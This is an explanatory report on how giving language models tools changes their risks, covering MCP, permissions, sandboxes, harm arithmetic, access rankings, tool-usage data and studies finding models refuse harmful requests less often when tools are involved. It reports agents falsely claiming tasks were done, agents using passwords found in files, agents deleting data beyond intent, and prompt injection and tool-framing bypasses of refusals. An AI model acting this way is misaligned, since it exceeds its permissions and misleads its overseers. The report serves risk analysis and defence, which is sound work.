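# How Tool Access Changes the Risks of AI Systems: From Chat Assistants to Agents

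## What changes when a chat assistant is given tools?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. A chat assistant is a language model that only produces text or other content, such as images, for a person to see. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can act, receive the result and act again. Tools are ordinary software functions outside the model, such as web search or a program that sends email.

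A chat assistant does harm through what people do with its output. It can give wrong medical advice or help a fraudster write a letter, but someone has to follow the advice or send the letter. An agent can use tools to act directly. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "is not limited to the assistant message" because Codex can alter files on the user's machine.

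The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter before choosing to define an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Solomon Hykes gave a darker definition at a conference in June 2025, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop", which Willison (2025) recorded with approval. Business people often use the word differently, to mean a replacement for human staff.

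### One request through two systems

Suppose a manager at a small company types "remove our inactive customers" into a chat assistant that has no connection to the company's records. It might respond with a question about what counts as inactive, or with a database command that deletes everyone who has ordered nothing for a year and a suggestion to make a backup first. No customer is deleted until a person opens the database, pastes in the command and runs it. Granados (2026) complains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that "you become its hands", and the model's output has to rely on guesses about systems it cannot access. But this slow manual step is also a check, because someone about to delete 1,840 of 2,500 customers may stop and question the number.

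When the same model is connected to the database, software puts a list of tools into the model's context before the manager's request reaches it. The context is the text from which the model produces its next output. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's inputs. This company's list might include "run_query", a tool that runs a command on the customer database and returns the result.

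The model then produces a tool call instead of an answer, which is a structured request that surrounding software carries out. Here the call names "run_query" and supplies a query that counts the customers with no order in the past year. The query has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own, and that it receives only the tool's schema and results, not the code behind them. The software that runs the tool is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

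The harness runs the query, adds the result, 1,840, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then outputs a second tool call to delete those records, and the harness runs that too. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call, in this case "I removed 1,840 inactive customers." Bolin says a single turn of this kind can contain hundreds of tool calls.

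Suppose 300 of those customers pay by annual contract and place no orders between renewals. The manager had a chance to notice this in the chat version, but the agent went straight from guessing what "inactive" meant to deleting the customers' records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists ambiguous tasks as a common source of unexpected behaviour in agents.

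Whatever a tool returns also becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next output. This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. For example, the "notes" field of a customer record could contain such instructions.

### Where the Model Context Protocol fits

Developers once wrote a separate connector to link each AI product to each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced much of that work. Many AI systems now use it to connect to outside tools and data. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard.

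Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a code editor or a desktop assistant. A server is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's computer or on the internet. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.

In the customer example, a client asks the database server for its list of tools and receives the description of "run_query". The host gathers the descriptions from all its servers into one registry for the model, according to an overview of the Model Context Protocol. When the model produces a tool call, the host routes it through the right client, the server runs the query, and the result returns by the same route.

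The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what it needs. This protects privacy, but it also means that the database server normally receives the deletion request without the sentence that led to it. The server can therefore check whether the caller is allowed to delete rows, but not whether the manager meant these rows.

Tool errors return to the model through the same channel as tool results. For example, many databases refuse to delete a customer while invoices still refer to that customer. A person who pasted in the command from a chat assistant may stop there. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The retry might only fix a mistyped date, but the model might also delete the invoices so that it can delete the customer.

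The same document recommends that hosts be built so that a human can always deny a tool call, but the NSA points out that the protocol cannot enforce this. The NSA adds that a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does, including which tools it offers, without new approval. In July 2026, two months after the NSA's guidance, the maintainers announced a revision of the protocol on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The revision tightened the rules on authorization and reworked how a server can pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. The database company Supabase welcomed the second change as a way to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

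### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Controls outside the model determine what the deletion can affect. A permission is a rule about which actions an account or program may take. For example, the company's database might let one account read customer records and let another delete them. A credential is a password, key or token that proves authority to another system. When "run_query" connects to the database, it presents a credential, and the database applies the permissions that go with it. If the tool holds an administrator's password, the agent has an administrator's permissions, regardless of the manager's own job.

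A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems. It might consist of a single folder with no network connection. It restricts only what runs inside it, and people can easily mistake what that includes. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run outside it and have to supply their own guardrails. According to the MCP project's security notes, a server on the user's own computer may run with the same privileges as the program that started it.

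The traditional remedy is least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat it as critical for agents because an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. One of their examples of violating this rule is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. For the inactive customers, the agent might get a credential that can mark a record as archived but cannot delete it. If the agent then guessed wrong about what "inactive" meant, correcting the records would take an afternoon.

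### Autonomy, goals and action space

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that classified more than 177,000 tools, separates three properties of AI agents. Autonomy is the ability to complete tasks without outside direction, and it depends on the system's configuration. For instance, some coding agents have a setting that skips requests for permission. Goal complexity is the ability to pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts and planning over a long period, and it depends mainly on the model and its memory. The action space is the set of actions that a system's tools and permissions allow. Each action that the system's surroundings make possible is called an affordance.

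An agent can have low autonomy and a large action space, or the reverse. Suppose one agent has full rights to delete customer records but stops for approval before every step. It can still destroy the database if a tired manager approves the wrong step. Suppose another agent works through the night on a market analysis, planning dozens of steps ahead. Because it has only read-only access to sales figures, it cannot delete customer records, however elaborate its plan.

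*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises as the ability to interact directly with an environment, is the closest of the four to action space. Generality is the range of roles and tasks an agent can handle, so a system can be highly general and still be unable to change anything.

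The three properties are worth checking separately in a given system, but they are not fully independent. Stein holds that goal complexity does not depend on tools, yet Willison thinks extra tools are the most promising way to give an agent long-term memory, and Anthropic lists memory among its standard tools. Adding a tool can therefore let an agent follow longer plans.

Stein also classifies tools by function and by generality. The three functions are perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data or concepts), and action (changing something outside the model). A narrow tool performs one fixed task, such as looking up tickets on one website, while a general-purpose tool gives the model access to an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a shell.

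A list of tools can still understate what a system might access or change. Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can open through a dedicated tool, but also through a browser with the user's login or through code that carries the right token. A system's reach is broader than its list of tools and includes everything it could change or expose with those tools and the credentials it holds or can find. An agent whose only database tool is read-only could still delete data if it can open a file containing an administrator's password and use that password through another tool.

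### Why one shell tool is enough

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and has the computer's operating system carry them out. The description of the shell tool in Codex, as Bolin reproduces it, begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output". The schema has fields for a command, a folder to work in and a time limit.

A weather tool takes only the name of a city, so the worst a wrong input can do is fetch the forecast for the wrong place. A shell tool's schema specifies the form of the input but doesn't limit what the command does. A command can list the files in a folder, erase them, install new software, send a document to a website, or read a password from a settings file and use it to log in to a customer database. The assistant's action space becomes whatever the account running the shell may do on that machine, plus whatever the machine can contact.

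The shell also completes the loop by returning the output of each command, so the model can inspect the system, try something, read the error and try again. A company can therefore turn a chat product into an agent by adding one tool, while keeping the same model and nearly the same interface, so a product's name is a poor guide to what it can change. OpenAI did something close to this in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, which Willison describes as an option that users switch on inside ChatGPT to let it operate a real web browser.

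The risk depends as much on where the shell runs as on whether the assistant has one. A disastrous command damages only the sandbox if it runs in an empty one with no network access or credentials, but the same command may affect the whole company if it runs on an administrator's laptop.

### Breaking down the harm

Tools can alter risk at several points between a request and a loss, and a simple product keeps those points apart:

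Expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance it is completed × damage × share not recovered

Expected harm is the average loss over many repetitions. A harmful attempt may be an honest mistake, such as deleting contract customers, or a violation of a rule. For a chat assistant, an attempt is advice or a command that would do harm if someone followed it. An attempted violation is a forbidden action the model tries to take, and a completed violation is one that takes effect. The last factor reflects an action's reversibility, meaning how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo it.

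The figures below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a harmful attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance it is completed | 5% | 80% |
| Damage if completed | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Share not recovered | 10% | 50% |
| Expected harm | $1,000 | $80,000 |

Both systems make ten harmful attempts. With the chat assistant, people carry out an average of 0.5 attempts, causing $10,000 of damage, of which $1,000 is never recovered. The agent completes eight attempts, causing $160,000 of damage, of which $80,000 is never recovered. The agent's unrecovered damage is 80 times as great, even though the model is no worse, because completion is 16 times as likely and the unrecovered share is five times as large.

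The example holds three factors constant, but in practice tools may change them too. People hand over more tasks when the software can finish them, the rate of harmful attempts may differ once a model can act, and damage grows with reach. Different remedies also address different factors. A sandbox or an approval step lowers the chance that a harmful attempt is completed, least privilege limits the damage, and backups improve recovery. A deployment tier, a class of permitted use with its own entry conditions and safeguards, can set requirements for several factors at once. Some actions have no readily available remedy. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

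One weakness of the formula is that its factors depend on one another. Suppose four of the agent's eight completed mistakes cost $1,000 each and a backup reverses them entirely, while the other four cost $39,000 each and cannot be reversed. Average damage is still $20,000 and the average unrecovered share is still 50%, so the formula still gives $80,000. The true loss is four times $39,000, or $156,000. The formula is correct only if its last factor is the unrecovered share of total damage, here 97.5%, rather than the average share across incidents. Large losses may well be harder to undo, so multiplying simple averages is likely to understate the harm.

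An average also doesn't show whether losses are small and frequent or large and rare. An expected loss of $80,000 could mean eight mistakes that cost $10,000 each, which a company can budget for, or a one in a hundred chance of losing $8 million, which might close the company. Agents tend towards the second pattern when many of them share a model. Stein warns that a single faulty update to a widely used model could cause the same failure in every agent built on it, and the ten harmful attempts would then happen at once.

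## Which kinds of access can do the most damage?

An agent can do the most damage with access that leads to further access, such as an administrator's password or the right to change permissions. Irreversible actions with no limits on them, such as emptying a cryptocurrency wallet, are nearly as dangerous. A shell or a web browser may allow both, depending on the accounts and systems it can reach. For example, a delete function that runs with an administrator's authority can do more harm than a shell in an empty sandbox.

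### Ten kinds of access compared

Most agents have several kinds of access at once. These kinds differ in what they let an agent do that it couldn't do before, how far the effects spread, and whether someone can undo them.

| Kind of access | What it newly allows | How far the effects spread | Whether someone can undo them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Taking in documents, code and any passwords stored in them | No further than the agent's output, unless another tool sends the contents elsewhere | Nothing needs undoing until the contents leak, and then nobody can recall them |
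| Writing files | Editing, overwriting and deleting | Every person and program that uses the files | Usually, with a version history or backup |
| Shell | Anything the account may do on the machine | The machine and whatever it can contact | Depends on the command |
| Database | Changing thousands of records with one command | Every application that relies on the records | Yes with a separate backup, minus the changes since the last one |
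| Network | Fetching outside material and sending data out | Any service that accepts the connection | Blocking the connection stops further traffic but doesn't bring data back |
| Credentials | Acting with another account's authority | Every system that accepts the credential | Replacing the credential stops further use but doesn't reverse earlier actions |
| Messaging | Making statements in the name of a person or company | Everyone who receives or forwards the message | A correction can follow, but people have already read the original |
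| Payments | Transferring money | Up to the account's balance or payment limit | Sometimes within a cancellation period, rarely after settlement |
| Physical equipment | Moving objects and changing machine settings | People and property nearby | Stopping the machine prevents further harm but doesn't heal an injury |
| Starting other agents | Running many tasks at once with delegated permissions | The combined reach of all the agents | Someone has to find and stop each agent, then deal with each action |

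In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) divide the actions of agents at financial institutions into twelve classes, from reading data to changing permissions and creating other agents. They grade an internal note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse and a released wire transfer as irreversible. They grade changes to permissions and infrastructure as "irreversible and risk-amplifying". An administrator can often restore an old permission in a minute, but that does not reverse whatever the agent did in the meantime.

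Hsu and colleagues give reading no grade on this scale because it changes nothing, and they leave leaks and theft through security flaws out of scope. But they separately record how sensitive an agent's data are, and accept that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also treats access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor. The risk grows if the agent's memory keeps such data between sessions.

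Retrieving data can be riskier than changing it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8. These scores are Claude's estimates of danger and do not measure actual harm. Anthropic also could not tell which actions were simulated.

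The damage an agent can do with write access depends on what the files are for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. Firewall logs record network traffic, so the company loses evidence it might need to find out what else went wrong.

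One tool can also make both trivial and serious changes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to each call, including its inputs, rather than to the tool. In its scheme, adding a private calendar entry is a reversible, low-impact change, but moving a meeting and notifying everyone invited belongs in a higher tier. A "delete_customers" function might remove a dozen records when filtered to test accounts, but it would remove every customer if the filter were empty.

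The ability to start other agents increases the damage that other kinds of access can do. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they do something none could do alone. A company that checks permissions one agent at a time could miss this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that operators may not always see which sub-agents an agent has started.

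Someone also has to notice an action before it can be undone. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents whose tools included a shell. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. If a company keeps backups for seven days and discovers such a false report on the eighth, the backups may no longer help.

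### How NIST classifies tools

*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2025, contains two taxonomies of tools. They developed from a January 2025 workshop with about 140 experts.

The functional taxonomy divides tools into perception, reasoning and action, and splits action tools into seven types:

- authentication, such as logging in or using a digital wallet
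- computer use, such as operating a website or a desktop application
- running code, including file operations
- software extensions, such as a calendar or social media connection
- physical extensions, such as a robotic arm
- human interaction, such as phone calls
- agent interaction, such as starting sub-agents

A developer can use this list to tell customers what an agent can do. The list doesn't help much with ranking tools by the damage they could cause, because a tool that posts a birthday greeting and one that publishes a company's financial results both count as software extensions.

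The access taxonomy classifies tools by what they may change and where they operate. An environment is trusted if the operator controls its contents or has checked them, while the open internet is untrusted. NIST gives an example of an agent for each combination.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a collection of documents | Using one application through its interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
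| Untrusted | Researching a topic on the web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

Expected harm depends on how likely a harmful attempt is and how much damage it can do. Exposure to untrusted material raises the likelihood, since a web page may contain a prompt injection, and write permission raises the potential damage. An agent that uses a whole computer and encounters untrusted material is the worst case for both.

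This grid leaves out how much authority the agent has. A coding agent that edits a student's hobby project and one that deploys a bank's payment software both belong in the cell for coding in a trusted repository. The bank's agent could do far more damage than a browser agent that is not logged in to anything, even though the grid places the browser agent in the riskier environment. NIST acknowledges that a risk-based taxonomy has to account for how people deploy a tool. Workshop participants suggested asking how severe the possible harms are, whether their effects linger or compound, and whether they are reversible.

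### Stein's five attributes

Stein took the functional categories from NIST and built them into a list of five attributes that enlarge the action space and increase risk:

- The tool acts instead of only perceiving or reasoning.
- It opens an unconstrained environment.
- It supports high-stakes work.
- People use it widely, across many tasks and countries.
- An AI system helped to write it.

The first three describe what a particular agent could do. Wide use matters because a fault could appear in many places at once. AI authorship matters because developers' time no longer limits the supply of new tools, which may multiply faster than people can review them. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

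The stakes are hard to measure. Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. But a systems administrator can delete a company's live database, so an occupation's average stakes are a poor guide to the worst thing a tool can do. The measure can also overstate the stakes. Stein notes that tools for medical occupations might process images without being able to authorise a prescription. Stein suggests that future taxonomies could record how reversible and consequential an action is.

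### A shell and a readable password

Suppose the company with 2,500 customers gives an agent a shell on a computer that can contact the customer database. The agent has no database password, so the database would reject a command to delete every customer's record.

Suppose another agent can read files on that computer but has no shell, and a developer has left the database administrator's password in a settings file. The agent might reveal the password in its output, which would be serious, but someone else would have to use it to log in to the database.

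An agent that can read files and run shell commands can find the database password in a settings file, pass it to the database's command-line program and delete the customer records. A shell can read files without a separate tool, so an agent with shell access needs only a password stored somewhere its account can open. If the same password also opens the backup storage, the agent can make the loss permanent by deleting the backups too.

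Agents often have such passwords within reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems hold secrets such as the keys their tools require, and that organisations sometimes share one key among several agents or leave it unchanged. Agents also commonly lack credentials they need. Anthropic found that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work of its own accord, it did so in 12% of cases to request missing credentials, tokens or access. The user can refuse such a request, but has no chance to refuse if the agent finds a working password and uses it.

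### Narrow tools with wide authority

Stein holds that general-purpose action tools expand the range of actions an AI system can take the most, while narrow action tools expand it only somewhat. This view is reasonable because a browser logged in to the user's bank can make payments, and the same browser can send email or change a password. IMDA similarly says that agents that control a computer can take any action a person could take with a screen and keyboard.

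General-purpose tools are also harder to restrict. The purpose and danger of a cryptocurrency transfer tool are obvious, so its operator can set a limit on each payment. But a browser may download a necessary file or malware, and Stein expects users to find it hard to review every such action as these tools spread.

Even a narrow tool can do a lot of damage if it has enough authority. In February 2026, an autonomous trading bot called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the bot's developer, pashpashpash, explains how it happened. A stranger on social media asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of the token to send, then checked its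 balance after the purchase instead of before. The wallet held 52 million tokens because the token's creator had given the bot a large share of the supply days earlier. The bot had lost its memory of that gift in a session reset, so it sent the whole balance.

An agent can cause this loss with a function that takes only a recipient and an amount. It doesn't need a shell or a stolen password. Removing every general-purpose tool would have left the transfer function just as dangerous, but a limit of $500 per payment would have reduced the loss by more than 99%.

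A delete function with an administrator's credential may accept only a table name, but if it can delete any table, one call can destroy the customer records. A shell in an empty sandbox accepts far more commands but has no customer records to destroy. A more general tool makes more kinds of harm possible and makes them harder to foresee, but the size of the worst single loss depends on the permissions the tool runs with.

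Adding up an agent's tools can hide this difference. *Recursive Governance* (2026) examines a simple risk score in which each tool adds a weight according to its class:

Risk = impact × autonomy + sum of the weights of all tools

Each tool has a weight of 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes a reversible change and 5 if it makes an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. An agent with 30 tools for reading internal data would get 15 points, while an agent whose only tool sends wire transfers would get 5. If their impact and autonomy scores were equal, the agent that can only read data would appear riskier than the one that can send money. The paper addresses this by measuring the number of tools separately from their severity and limiting the total. A shell still fits badly into the four classes because its class depends on the command.

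### A ranking

If an agent has normal working permissions and a company has ordinary backups, a reasonable order of concern is:

1. Administrator credentials and the power to change permissions
2. Irreversible actions without a low limit, such as large payments, deletions that include the backups, and control of equipment near people
3. A shell, a browser or a whole computer with network access and an ordinary user's account
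4. Messages and data sent outside the organisation
5. Changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, tickets and edits to files with a version history
6. Reading without any way to send the contents out

Administrator credentials rank first because they can provide every other kind of access on the list. Unlimited permission to take irreversible actions ranks above a shell because a single mistaken call is enough to cause a large loss. With a shell on an ordinary account, a large loss normally takes several steps, such as finding a password and then using it, and each step might fail. A shell on an account that can already read such passwords belongs at the top. Permission to start other agents has no fixed rank because it multiplies whatever access the new agents receive.

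Access to physical equipment is the hardest kind to rank because the possible damage depends on where the equipment is. A robotic arm in a locked laboratory might break some glassware, but the same arm beside a worker could kill someone. Restoring a backup cannot reverse a death, and a ranking by financial loss would understate the harm.

Putting read access in sixth and last place is also open to dispute. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Their argument is convincing for public or routine data. But read access to medical records or trade secrets belongs in last place only if the agent has no network connection or message tool, and few useful agents lack both.

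Practitioners disagree about how risky access to accounts is. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent may not handle changes to permissions or security, which agrees with the top of the ranking. But the agent resolves password resets and access requests without an engineer, because Dayos considers them minor and fully reversible. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which sorts 968 tools by keywords, puts a tool that changes passwords among the 21 in its high-risk tier, along with shells and tools that send messages.

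The disagreement largely disappears once we know whose password is being reset. Resetting a junior employee's forgotten password restores access they already had, but resetting the chief administrator's password and giving the new one to the wrong person could give that person control of the whole company's systems. Keywords cannot capture this difference. They can also put similar tools in different tiers. *Beyond the Black Box* lists "run-code" in the medium tier and "python_exec" in the high tier, although both names suggest a tool that runs whatever code the model writes.

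### What tools people install

Stein's census of public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 is the best public evidence of how the supply of tools has changed. Stein searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest, and added listings from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates and entries that were not real servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

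Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then classified the tools. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Six experts checked whether servers were general-purpose or narrow and agreed with the model 72% of the time, so the split between general-purpose and narrow tools is less certain than the split between action and perception.

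Stein estimated usage by counting downloads from NPM and PyPI, two large public collections of software packages. These counts covered 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though Stein's summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website gives the starting figure as 24%. Among tools from registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

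Browser and computer control accounted for much of the change. Early downloads were mostly of tools for perception and reasoning. Application-specific tools led the first increase in action tools, with a small contribution from tools that run code. Later, software that operates a browser, phone or desktop took the largest share. One popular example is Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent use websites through a browser.

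General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved action. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up only 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Among perception tools, however, 95% of downloads were for narrow tools.

Narrow tools with serious consequences also became more common. Stein counted 47 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse.

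This census measures usage by downloads, which count installations rather than tool calls. An agent might install a server and use it a thousand times or never. The count may also rise each time a developer sets up a new virtual machine, and it leaves out ready-made connectors that people add to chat products. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The method also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages. Each installation adds 15 uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only ever reads one page. Some of the rise to 65% could come from the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools. The census is good evidence that more agents can act, but weak evidence of how often they do.

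For *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere gathered 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven public directories in May 2026. This is nearly four times as many tools as Stein found, but the two collections used different sources and rules, so the difference does not measure growth. Like Stein, Cohere found that computing accounts for most of the tools that match any occupation. Its figures cover the tools developers have published, not their use.

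Cohere also tested whether a tool could perform a recognised work task from start to finish, and only 2.6% of tools could. This test is a poor measure of how much damage a tool can do. A function that deletes a database table would fail it, however much authority the function had, because deleting a table doesn't complete any occupation's task.

### What agents do with their tools

Companies that process agents' tool calls can count actions directly, and their figures show much more reading than the downloads suggest. *Agents @ Work*, from Composio, which connects agents to other businesses' applications, reports that 93% of actions in a week of November 2026 were reads, while 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reports a much higher share of writes. They make up nearly a third of the more than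 five million tool calls on its MCP server every working day.

The kind of work explains much of the difference. On Composio's platform, where communication applications account for more than 40% of activity, agents read 44 times for each write in email and 65 times in chat. They read seven times for each write in commerce and finance, but only 1.8 times in customer support. About 36% of support actions are therefore writes, which is close to Atlassian's figure for agents that create and update work items.

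Both sets of numbers come from companies that sell these connections, and each set covers only that company's customers. Atlassian presents its high share of writes as a sign that agents are doing real work. The two companies may also count differently. Composio counts each request to an application as one action, so an agent that reads ten pages of search results before changing one record could add ten reads and one write.

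Irreversible actions can be numerous even when they make up a small share of tool calls. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls occurred evenly and independently, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The real share of agents that do so is probably lower, because a customer service agent may send many emails while a coding agent sends none. These are also company figures, and Claude classified the calls.

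Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and much of that work is easy to reverse. If agents moved from editing code to making payments, the same low percentage of irreversible calls could do more damage.

Independent data show that coding agents rely heavily on the shell. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls from agents that worked on public GitHub projects between May 2025 and September 2026. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell use 37.4%. Sessions averaged 45.6 calls, so an agent used the shell about 17 times per session. Nearly all these sessions ran GitHub's own Copilot agent, and each began in a fresh sandbox, so frequent use of a powerful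 tool doesn't necessarily mean broad access to other systems.

Agents may prefer a general-purpose tool even when narrower ones are available. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 in simulated office workspaces with separate tools for files, spreadsheets, documents, email and other functions. Across 180 runs, 87.6% of the direct tool calls went to the tool that runs code. The model used it to search files and inspect spreadsheets, even though it had dedicated tools for both. All these runs tested attacks, so the share might be different in ordinary work.

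This makes it harder to count reads and writes. A call to a dedicated spreadsheet tool shows roughly what the agent did, but a call that runs code might read a spreadsheet, change it or erase the folder. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the mix of commands agents run in Bash, a common shell, varies substantially with the kind of work. To find out how many of those roughly 10 million shell calls on GitHub changed something, an analyst would have to examine the commands themselves.

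## Does the same model behave less safely once it can act?

In most experiments, the same model behaves less safely once it can act. When researchers in 2026 gave a model the same harmful request with and without tools, it usually refused less often with tools. The drop in refusal rate ranged from about 2 percentage points in one leading commercial model to 84 points in a small open model released in 2024. Differences between the experiments explain part of that range.

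Agents already cause more harm than chat assistants because they complete more of their harmful attempts, and they would cause even more if they also refused less often. If an agent makes twice as many harmful attempts and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles.

Developers train models to refuse mainly by rating or correcting the text the models write. In chat, a written refusal is enough because the model can only produce text. An agent also has to avoid making the tool call, and training a model to write "I can't help with that" may not teach it to do so.

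### The same request with and without tools

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested models on 1,040 pairs of prompts covering 13 kinds of harm. In each pair, one prompt made a harmful request directly and the other expressed the same aim as a series of tool operations. Refusal rates were 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points lower for the tool versions. The open model GPT-OSS-20b refused 85.2% of the direct requests but only 45.0% of the tool versions. DeepSeek-Chat's refusal rate fell from 76.9% to 46.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 80.7% to 69.9%.

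Models complied with more than half of the tool versions for harms such as fraud and discrimination, but their refusal rate for hate speech stayed high. A fraudster can split a fraud into steps that look like ordinary office work, such as finding a customer and changing an address. Hate speech is harder to disguise this way because the harm is in the words.

This design changes both the wording of the request and the setting, and disguising a request as routine steps might also work in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept each request the same and changed the setting one step at a time. It tested eight open models on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, in four versions. The first asked for an ordinary written reply. The second added general instructions that encouraged tool use,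 but offered no tools. The third showed the model the tools but still asked for a written reply. The fourth told the model to use the tools to carry out the request.

| Harmful requests refused | Written reply | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
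| GPT-OSS-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling the models to behave like agents made little difference on its own. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the prompt still asked for a written reply. In the last version, refusals fell by a total of 15.5 to 84.4 points, but part of that drop came from a direct order to act. The scoring also differed, since an AI judge decided whether a written reply was a refusal, while the researchers checked the tool runs for calls to the harmful function.

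### How many chat refusals carry over?

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) followed individual requests from chat to tool use, because a fall in the refusal rate doesn't show what happened to each request. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in groups of three. Each group contained the same request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus the kind of pressure people use to get round refusals. They then used simple rules to check every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or entering "skip_approval" as a required approval number.

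Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

Conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

For example, Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. Across the five models, conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 52%.

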